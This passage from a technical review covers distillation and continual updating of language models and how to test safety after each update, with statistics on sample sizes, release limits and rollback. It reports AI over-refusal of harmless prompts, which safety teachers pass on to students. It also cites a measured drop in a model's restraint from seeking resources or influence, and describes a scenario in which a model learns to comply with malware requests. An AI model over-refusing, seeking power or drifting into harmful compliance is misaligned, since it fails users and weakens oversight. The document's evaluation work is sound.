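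The first average in the table covers 14 tests, three of them on safety. The second replaces the three safety scores with a single score that gives equal weight to refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones. The original model scored 35.7 on the first average and 38.4 on the second.

| Training | Steps | Hours on four GPUs | Average | With balanced safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher after another | 104 | 3.4 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
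| With 28 replay steps | 132 | 4.1 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| With 70 replay steps | 174 | 5.8 | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| With final recovery | 139 | 4.5 | 48.6 | 46.9 |
| All teachers together, two passes | 208 | 6.8 | 49.0 | 47.6 |

70 replay steps, recovery and joint training scored about equally well on the ordinary average. Repeated training runs differed by up to 0.75 points, so the small gaps between the methods mean little. A developer who has to train in sequence can apparently do as well as one with all the teachers available, at least at this size.

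The ranking changes under balanced safety because the methods that scored best on the first average refused so many harmless prompts. The original model complied with 89.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Compliance fell to 28.8% with joint training and to between 16% and 27% with recovery or 70 replay steps. The safety teacher complied with only 25.2%, so these students learned its over-refusal along with its caution.

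Students trained with 28 replay steps complied with 71–83% of harmless prompts, but they answered only 72–85% of XSTest's harmful prompts safely, compared with 97–99% for the more heavily protected students. With so little replay, the student forgot some of the safety teacher's safe behavior and some of its over-refusal. A developer should therefore check a safety specialist for over-refusal before using it as a teacher.

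Replay and recovery also scale differently as domains accumulate. With b replay steps for each earlier domain in every stage, K domains require bK(K − 1)/2 replay steps. At seven steps per domain, that is 70 steps for five domains but 735 for fifteen, compared with only 315 steps on new material for the fifteen. Recovery would take 105 steps for fifteen domains and require fifteen saved models. For a 70-billion-weight model, these would take up 2,100 GB, which is easy to keep on disk.

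Merging the specialists' weights with TIES, which keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, gave the highest average score, 52.3, without any training. But when Qiu merged the specialists one stage at a time, only 19.6% of the model's answers to a set of harmful prompts were safe, compared with 91.1% after 70 replay steps. Merging also had an advantage here because each specialist's weights had changed little, by at most 0.5% of their original size.

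### When specialists have drifted apart

Specialists that have trained for longer are harder to combine. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists, each trained with large-scale supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from a model with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active. The starting model averaged 70.1, and the specialists averaged 73.7 in their own domains. The best merging method recovered 42.3% of that gain, and ordinary MOPD recovered only 30.0%. On business tasks that require tools, ordinary MOPD lowered the score from 72.9 to 69.3, below the starting model's score.

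The paper's own version recovered 97.0%. Its student started as an average of the weights of the starting model and all six specialists, which made its likely next words more similar to the teachers'. The student then trained mainly on prompts that a specialist had solved and the starting model had not. Every teacher had equal weight, so a teacher whose prompts drew 5,500-token answers didn't outweigh one whose prompts drew 1,100-token answers. A frozen copy of the averaged model also served as a teacher, much as in replay, and a short final round concentrated on skills that still lagged.

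These percentages exaggerate the practical difference somewhat, since the total gain was only 3.6 points. Many of the tests were internal, and none of the six specialists covered safety. Still, the results suggest that a developer can't assume MOPD will work well just because it has worked on specialists that stayed close to their common starting point.

### Skills that the training prompts don't cover

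A student can match its teachers on the training tasks and still lose skills elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined specialists trained on different sets of mathematics problems into Qwen3-8B. On harder competition problems, the MOPD students scored an average of 11.2 points below the original model, and mixed reinforcement learning on the same sets scored 15.7 points below it.

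The specialists had also forgotten some of their competition skills, so the students might have inherited the loss. Even with a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, a student trained on narrow problem sets scored 3.0 points below the original model on average. When a tenth of the training problems were made more varied, the student outscored the original model on all five tests, so the breadth of the prompts mattered as well as the quality of the teacher.

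Replay also helped. When Wang and colleagues added coding prompts with the original model as the teacher, the score on one set of competition problems rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 0.18 points. Only five of the eight scores outside the training domain improved.

Separately learned skills didn't always combine, either. In one experiment, MOPD improved both coding and the use of long documents, but the score for coding with long documents stayed at 44%, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Mixed reinforcement learning reached 46%. It also overtook MOPD in a toy arithmetic task, so neither method is always better at combining skills. In a small trial on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, the researchers found no reason to think these limits become minor in larger models.

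Harmful requests often call for a similar combination of skills, though Wang and colleagues did not test refusals. To refuse a request to extend malware hidden in a large codebase, a model has to understand the code, keep track of the whole file and apply what it learned about safety. A student model might learn each of these skills from a different teacher and still fail to recognize the malware.

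### Unlabelled prompts and the choice of teacher

None of these pipelines trained on unfiltered traffic. Yang and colleagues included prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, but other models wrote the answers used for training. Upstage built its own tasks for agents and kept only those that passed automatic checks. Cursor's description of its five-hour cycle is still the clearest account of a company training on live use, but it covers only programming.

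MOPD could still use live prompts. The student writes the answers and the specialists score them, so training doesn't depend on whether users were pleased, and a hostile user's thumbs-up would have no effect. The developer could also give every domain equal weight, so that a sudden influx of programmers wouldn't change the balance between tasks. But the specialists would have to learn their skills from other data, and the student would learn nothing from users' corrections.

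Choosing a teacher for each prompt would be harder on deployment data than in the experiments, where every prompt came with a domain label. If a router misclassified a malware request as ordinary programming, it would send the request to the coding specialist, which averaged 42.4 on the safety tests in Qiu's experiment, compared with 62.7 for the safety specialist. Such errors could therefore train the student to refuse harmful programming requests less often. A developer could reduce this risk by running a safety classifier before the router and sending flagged prompts to the safety specialist, whatever their subject.

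## Testing each update before release

Most evidence for these methods comes from other models trained on other data, so a developer has to test its own model after an update to find out what the update did.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer starts by freezing a reference model, preferably one that has passed a full safety review. It then needs separate test sets for each major use, such as coding, writing and advice, as well as one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that look harmful. Together these measure how well the model performs tasks, refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, since any update can improve one of these while worsening another. The test prompts have to stay out of the training data and the replay buffer. If staff try them in the live product, the developer also has to remove those conversations from the logs.

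Testing an update on one set of harmful requests may not be enough. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama with both replay signals, its rate of harmful compliance fell on HarmBench but rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.7%, on the toxic prompts of another benchmark. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a permanent set, so that versions can be compared, and on a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests adding past failures to the permanent set and rerunning the tests whenever the prompt templates or the document collection change, since those changes can also weaken refusals.

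The developer should run both versions on the same servers, with the same settings and the same judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results for an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points from one server instance to another. Changing the settings can shift results far more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with step-by-step reasoning on and 42% with it off. If users or operators can turn reasoning off, the developer has to test the model both ways.

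Comparing individual requests before and after an update can reveal changes that overall rates hide. If an update makes the model comply with 30 harmful requests it used to refuse, and refuse 30 others it used to fulfil, the rate of harmful compliance stays the same even though 60 outcomes have changed. Abbas and colleagues propose tracking the share of requests whose outcome changes, such as from a refusal to an answer, and inspecting those requests. This measure doesn't detect a decline in the quality of answers if the model still answers the same requests.

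An update can't raise the error rate by more than the share of outcomes it changes, so a small share limits the possible damage. Apart from setting this limit, the share is a poor guide to harm. In *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), when 10% of the labels were corrupted, retraining a classifier changed 0.5% of its outputs and raised its error rate by 0.05 percentage points. With 30% corrupted, retraining changed three times as many outputs but raised the error rate by about 17 times as much.

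### Scores for a sequence of updates

After several updates, the results form a performance matrix with a row for each version and a column for each test set. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, use one to follow three small models through a series of tasks. Let a(i, j) be the score of version i on task j. Version 0 is the reference model, and update j trains on task j. After K updates, the average score and the measures of forgetting and transfer introduced earlier are

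average score = sum of a(K, j) / K

average forgetting = sum of [best score on j so far − a(K, j)] / (K − 1)

backward transfer = sum of [a(K, j) − a(j, j)] / (K − 1)

forward transfer = sum of [a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j)] / (K − 1)

The average score covers every task. Forgetting and backward transfer exclude the last task, because the model hasn't trained on anything after it, and forward transfer excludes the first.

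The scores in this example are invented. The refusal column gives the share of harmful test requests that the model refuses.

| Version | Refusal | Writing | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 94 | 59 | 48 | 67 |
| After safety training | 96 | 59 | 49 | 68 |
| After writing training | 94 | 70 | 52 | 72 |
| After coding training | 90 | 78 | 66 | 78 |

The average rises with every update, but harmful compliance has also risen, from 4% after safety training to 10%, if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as compliance. Backward transfer is still positive, at [(90 − 96) + (78 − 70)] / 2 = +1, which suggests that later training helped earlier skills. Forward transfer is [(59 − 59) + (52 − 48)] / 2 = +2. Average forgetting is (6 + 0) / 2 = 3, because it counts the gain in writing as zero. It shows that performance fell somewhere but doesn't identify the skill that got worse.

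Kaplan found the same problem in a preliminary run. The average score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the score for one of them, declining to seek unnecessary resources or influence, had fallen by about 18 points. A developer should therefore set a limit for each individual score and use the averages only as context.

Backward transfer also has no clear starting point on live traffic, because each update trains on a mixture of tasks and there is no moment when the model has "just learned" coding. The matrix still works if the developer compares the scores in each column with those of the reference model and the best earlier version.

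### How many prompts a test needs

A rate measured on a few hundred prompts is quite uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p, measured on n independent prompts, as

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. Before training, Llama complied with 14 of HarmBench's 240 requests, or 5.8%. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the interval runs from about 2.9% to 8.8%. This formula is unreliable for very low rates. If the model had complied with none of the requests, the formula would give a standard error of zero, but an exact interval would still extend to 1.5%.

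Comparing two versions takes more prompts, because both measurements are uncertain. Tools such as *evalci* (2026) calculate the number needed for a given power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| True rise in harmful compliance | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 5% to 12% | about 250 |
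| 5% to 8% | about 1,050 |
| 5% to 6% | about 8,200 |
| 5% to 5.1% | about 750,000 |

Many published safety tests are too small for a release decision. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and calculated that a test of that size could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. After Qwen was fine-tuned on entirely correct medical advice, its refusal rate on these requests fell from 87% to 79%, which was within the noise.

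The table assumes that each model answers its own random sample of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, the developer can analyse the differences prompt by prompt, which Miller recommends. If 4% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 1% switch the other way, the net rise is still 3 points, but about 430 prompts are enough to detect it.

Rewording the same request six times doesn't produce six independent prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. Sampling several replies to each prompt and averaging the results does help. Lowering the model's sampling temperature to make its replies less random is a mistake, because the developer would then be testing different behaviour from what users see.

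Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent test sets and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *evalci* offers standard corrections, but they require stronger evidence before a test counts as failed, so real damage is easier to miss. That may be acceptable for a minor writing benchmark, but for refusals it would be better to keep the uncorrected threshold and check any failure on new prompts.

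### Deciding by limits set in advance

A small test will rarely find significant harm even when an update is harmful, so finding none isn't enough to justify release. *AgentAssay* (2026) counts a drop in performance as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This avoids false alarms, but it lets an update pass when the evidence is weak. For safety, the developer can instead release an update only if the largest plausible rise in harmful compliance is below a limit.

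Suppose the limit is 3 points and the measured rate rises from 5.0% to 5.5%. With separate samples of 1,050 prompts, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the rise is about 2.1 points, so the update passes. With samples of 240 prompts, the upper end is about 3.9 points, so the update fails. An update that changes nothing would pass about 93% of the time with the larger samples and 45% with the smaller ones, which gives the developer a reason to build a large test set.

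A full rule also needs limits for over-refusal and for each major use. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) accept an update only if no measure worsens by more than its margin and at least one improves. The developer should write down the margins before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to make an exception for an update that is impressive in other ways.

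### Small losses that add up

A margin of 3 points is dangerous if the developer compares each version only with the previous one, because every update could lose almost 3 points and still pass. Even very small losses add up when updates are frequent. A developer that updates every five hours, as Cursor has done, releases 144 versions in 30 days. If each update lowers the refusal rate by 0.1 points, the total loss is 14.4 points. Comparing two consecutive versions would not reveal the decline, because detecting a change of 0.1 points takes about 750,000 prompts.

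Comparing every version with a fixed reference solves most of the problem. After 30 updates, or a little over six days, the loss reaches 3 points, and a test with 1,050 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on another, and the measure that got worse switched with each version. The approval rule allowed a loss of 5 points on either. When the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, the share of sick patients that the software detected fell from 78.8% to 71.5% in only about nine approved updates, and its accuracy on healthy patients fell by a similar amount.

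Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness because the manufacturer can give up most of an earlier improvement and still pass. In another simulation, the software started by detecting 69.7% of sick patients, improved, and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The final version detected 74.9% under this rule and 79.9% when each proposal had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version. These simulations used a simple classifier and a stable patient population, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

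With 144 versions a month, comparing each new one with all the others is impractical. The developer can reasonably compare it with just the reference and whichever earlier version scored best on each test set. The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the developer should rerun that earlier version alongside the new one instead of relying on its old score.

Errors also accumulate over repeated tests. If each test has a 5% chance of approving a bad update, a developer that tests a bad update every day will approve one about every three weeks. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals over a whole period, which requires stricter tests when updates are frequent.

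KL divergence from the reference model might serve as a warning sign that takes less work to check. Paula and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of prompts while training three models with about a billion weights each. Versions that had moved further from the reference model tended to score lower, with an overall correlation of −0.68. But the correlation was −0.85 when the models learned the tasks in one order and −0.29 in the reverse order, so they advise against using KL divergence to set thresholds yet.

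The choice of prompts also matters when monitoring drift. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, compared ways of teaching a model seven tasks. When Wu trained adapters, the model's internal activity on general mathematics and code drifted further with each task. When Wu updated only a separate memory table, this drift levelled off after the first task, yet the model forgot earlier tasks as much as it did with a single shared adapter. Forgetting tracked the drift on each task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85). A drift monitor for safety should therefore use harmful requests, and even then it can only indicate when the developer should run a proper test.

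### Do tests expire when a model keeps learning?

Some researchers argue that testing before release assumes a fixed model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change as people use it. Evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware, and the company releases it. Users then push back on refusals, often for legitimate reasons, and the model learns that giving in usually pleases them. Six months later, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use, even though nobody attacked it or decided to release a new version.

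The article proposes several replacements for a single test before release. Developers could limit how far a model may drift before it needs a new evaluation, log what it learns, and keep the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn. Regulators could monitor models continuously instead of certifying them once. The article also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but this check looks doubtful because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found the refusal direction to be a poor guide to safety. None of these proposals is fully developed, as the article acknowledges.

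A developer can collect traffic, train on it in batches and freeze each new version before release. An evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update, as the article acknowledges. Cursor's five-hour cycle works this way, so the company can test every version. For such systems, the practical question is whether the developer has the resources to test often enough.

Kanan, Mundt and colleagues warn that evaluation can cost more than fine-tuning. Their warning appears in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, a report on a seminar held in October 2025. Comprehensive benchmarks are expensive and still cover only a fraction of what a large model can do. But a basic safety check takes little compute. If a developer runs 1,050 harmful and 1,050 harmless prompts and the replies average 500 tokens, each update needs about a million tokens of output, compared with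 the billions that Cursor collects per cycle. A developer could run this check and a few short skill tests on every version, and run the full benchmarks once a week.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, agree that testing after every step would be ideal, but consider it infeasible when a system adapts often and separately for each user. They want evaluators to study the different ways a system might change as it learns. Evaluators would let sandboxed copies of the system learn from many simulated users, some of them hostile, and pause regularly to test each copy. They would then use the results to train a monitor to predict which experiences lead to unsafe behaviour.

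The paper also explains why this might fail. Tiny differences between two users' conversations could grow until prediction becomes impossible, as happens with the weather. Or the system could have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach the bad ones. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it is unknown whether real systems behave this way. It mainly addresses systems that adapt automatically and continuously, and explicitly excludes new versions released by a company. The argument is therefore much stronger against agents with growing memories than against batched weight updates.

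### Staged release and rollback

A new version that passes the tests may still need a staged release, in which the developer first gives it to a small random share of users and compares their experience with everyone else's. This is a good way to find crashes, slow replies and common complaints that the test sets missed.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first is a poor way to find weakened refusals. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 1% of them contain a harmful request, and 1% of users get the new version. That version will receive about 100 harmful requests a day, so collecting the 1,050 needed to detect a rise in compliance from 5% to 8% takes more than ten days. In a five-hour update cycle, it would receive only about 21. The developer can get an answer sooner by running the new version on recent hostile prompts without showing users its replies. A judge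 then has to grade these replies.

The developer should decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback and who can order one. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor detects trouble. For batched updates, the developer can simply keep the old weights ready to serve. The developer also has to restore the router, prompt templates and memory that were used with those weights, since no one has tested the old weights with a new router.

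Going back one version may not be enough. If refusals have declined over 50 updates, the previous version has almost the same fault, so the developer should return to the last one that passed the full set of tests. The training data also needs attention, because the data that caused the fault is still in the logs and the same training run would probably produce the same result. Training on conversations recorded under the faulty version could also bring the fault back, since they contain its bad answers and users' reactions to them.

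### Models that differ by user

Some systems learn separately for each user, through a personal adapter or a memory of past conversations, so there is no single version to test. Running 2,100 safety prompts on a million personal versions would require 2.1 billion replies, and the results would start to go out of date as soon as people used the system again.

The developer can test a random sample instead. If 300 personal copies all pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all copies would fail. But 1% of a million is 10,000 users, and the developer would learn little from a random sample about the few people who deliberately steer their copies towards unsafe behaviour. It would make sense to focus more testing on copies whose responses to harmful requests have changed most, and on those whose users often push back on refusals.

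One advantage of personal versions is that a fault in one person's adapter doesn't affect anyone else, so the developer can reset that adapter alone. Fewer would need resetting if the developer limited how much each version could learn before its next safety test, an approach Pacchiardi and colleagues call gated adaptation. A shared safety classifier would also give some protection between tests, if it doesn't learn from the same users.
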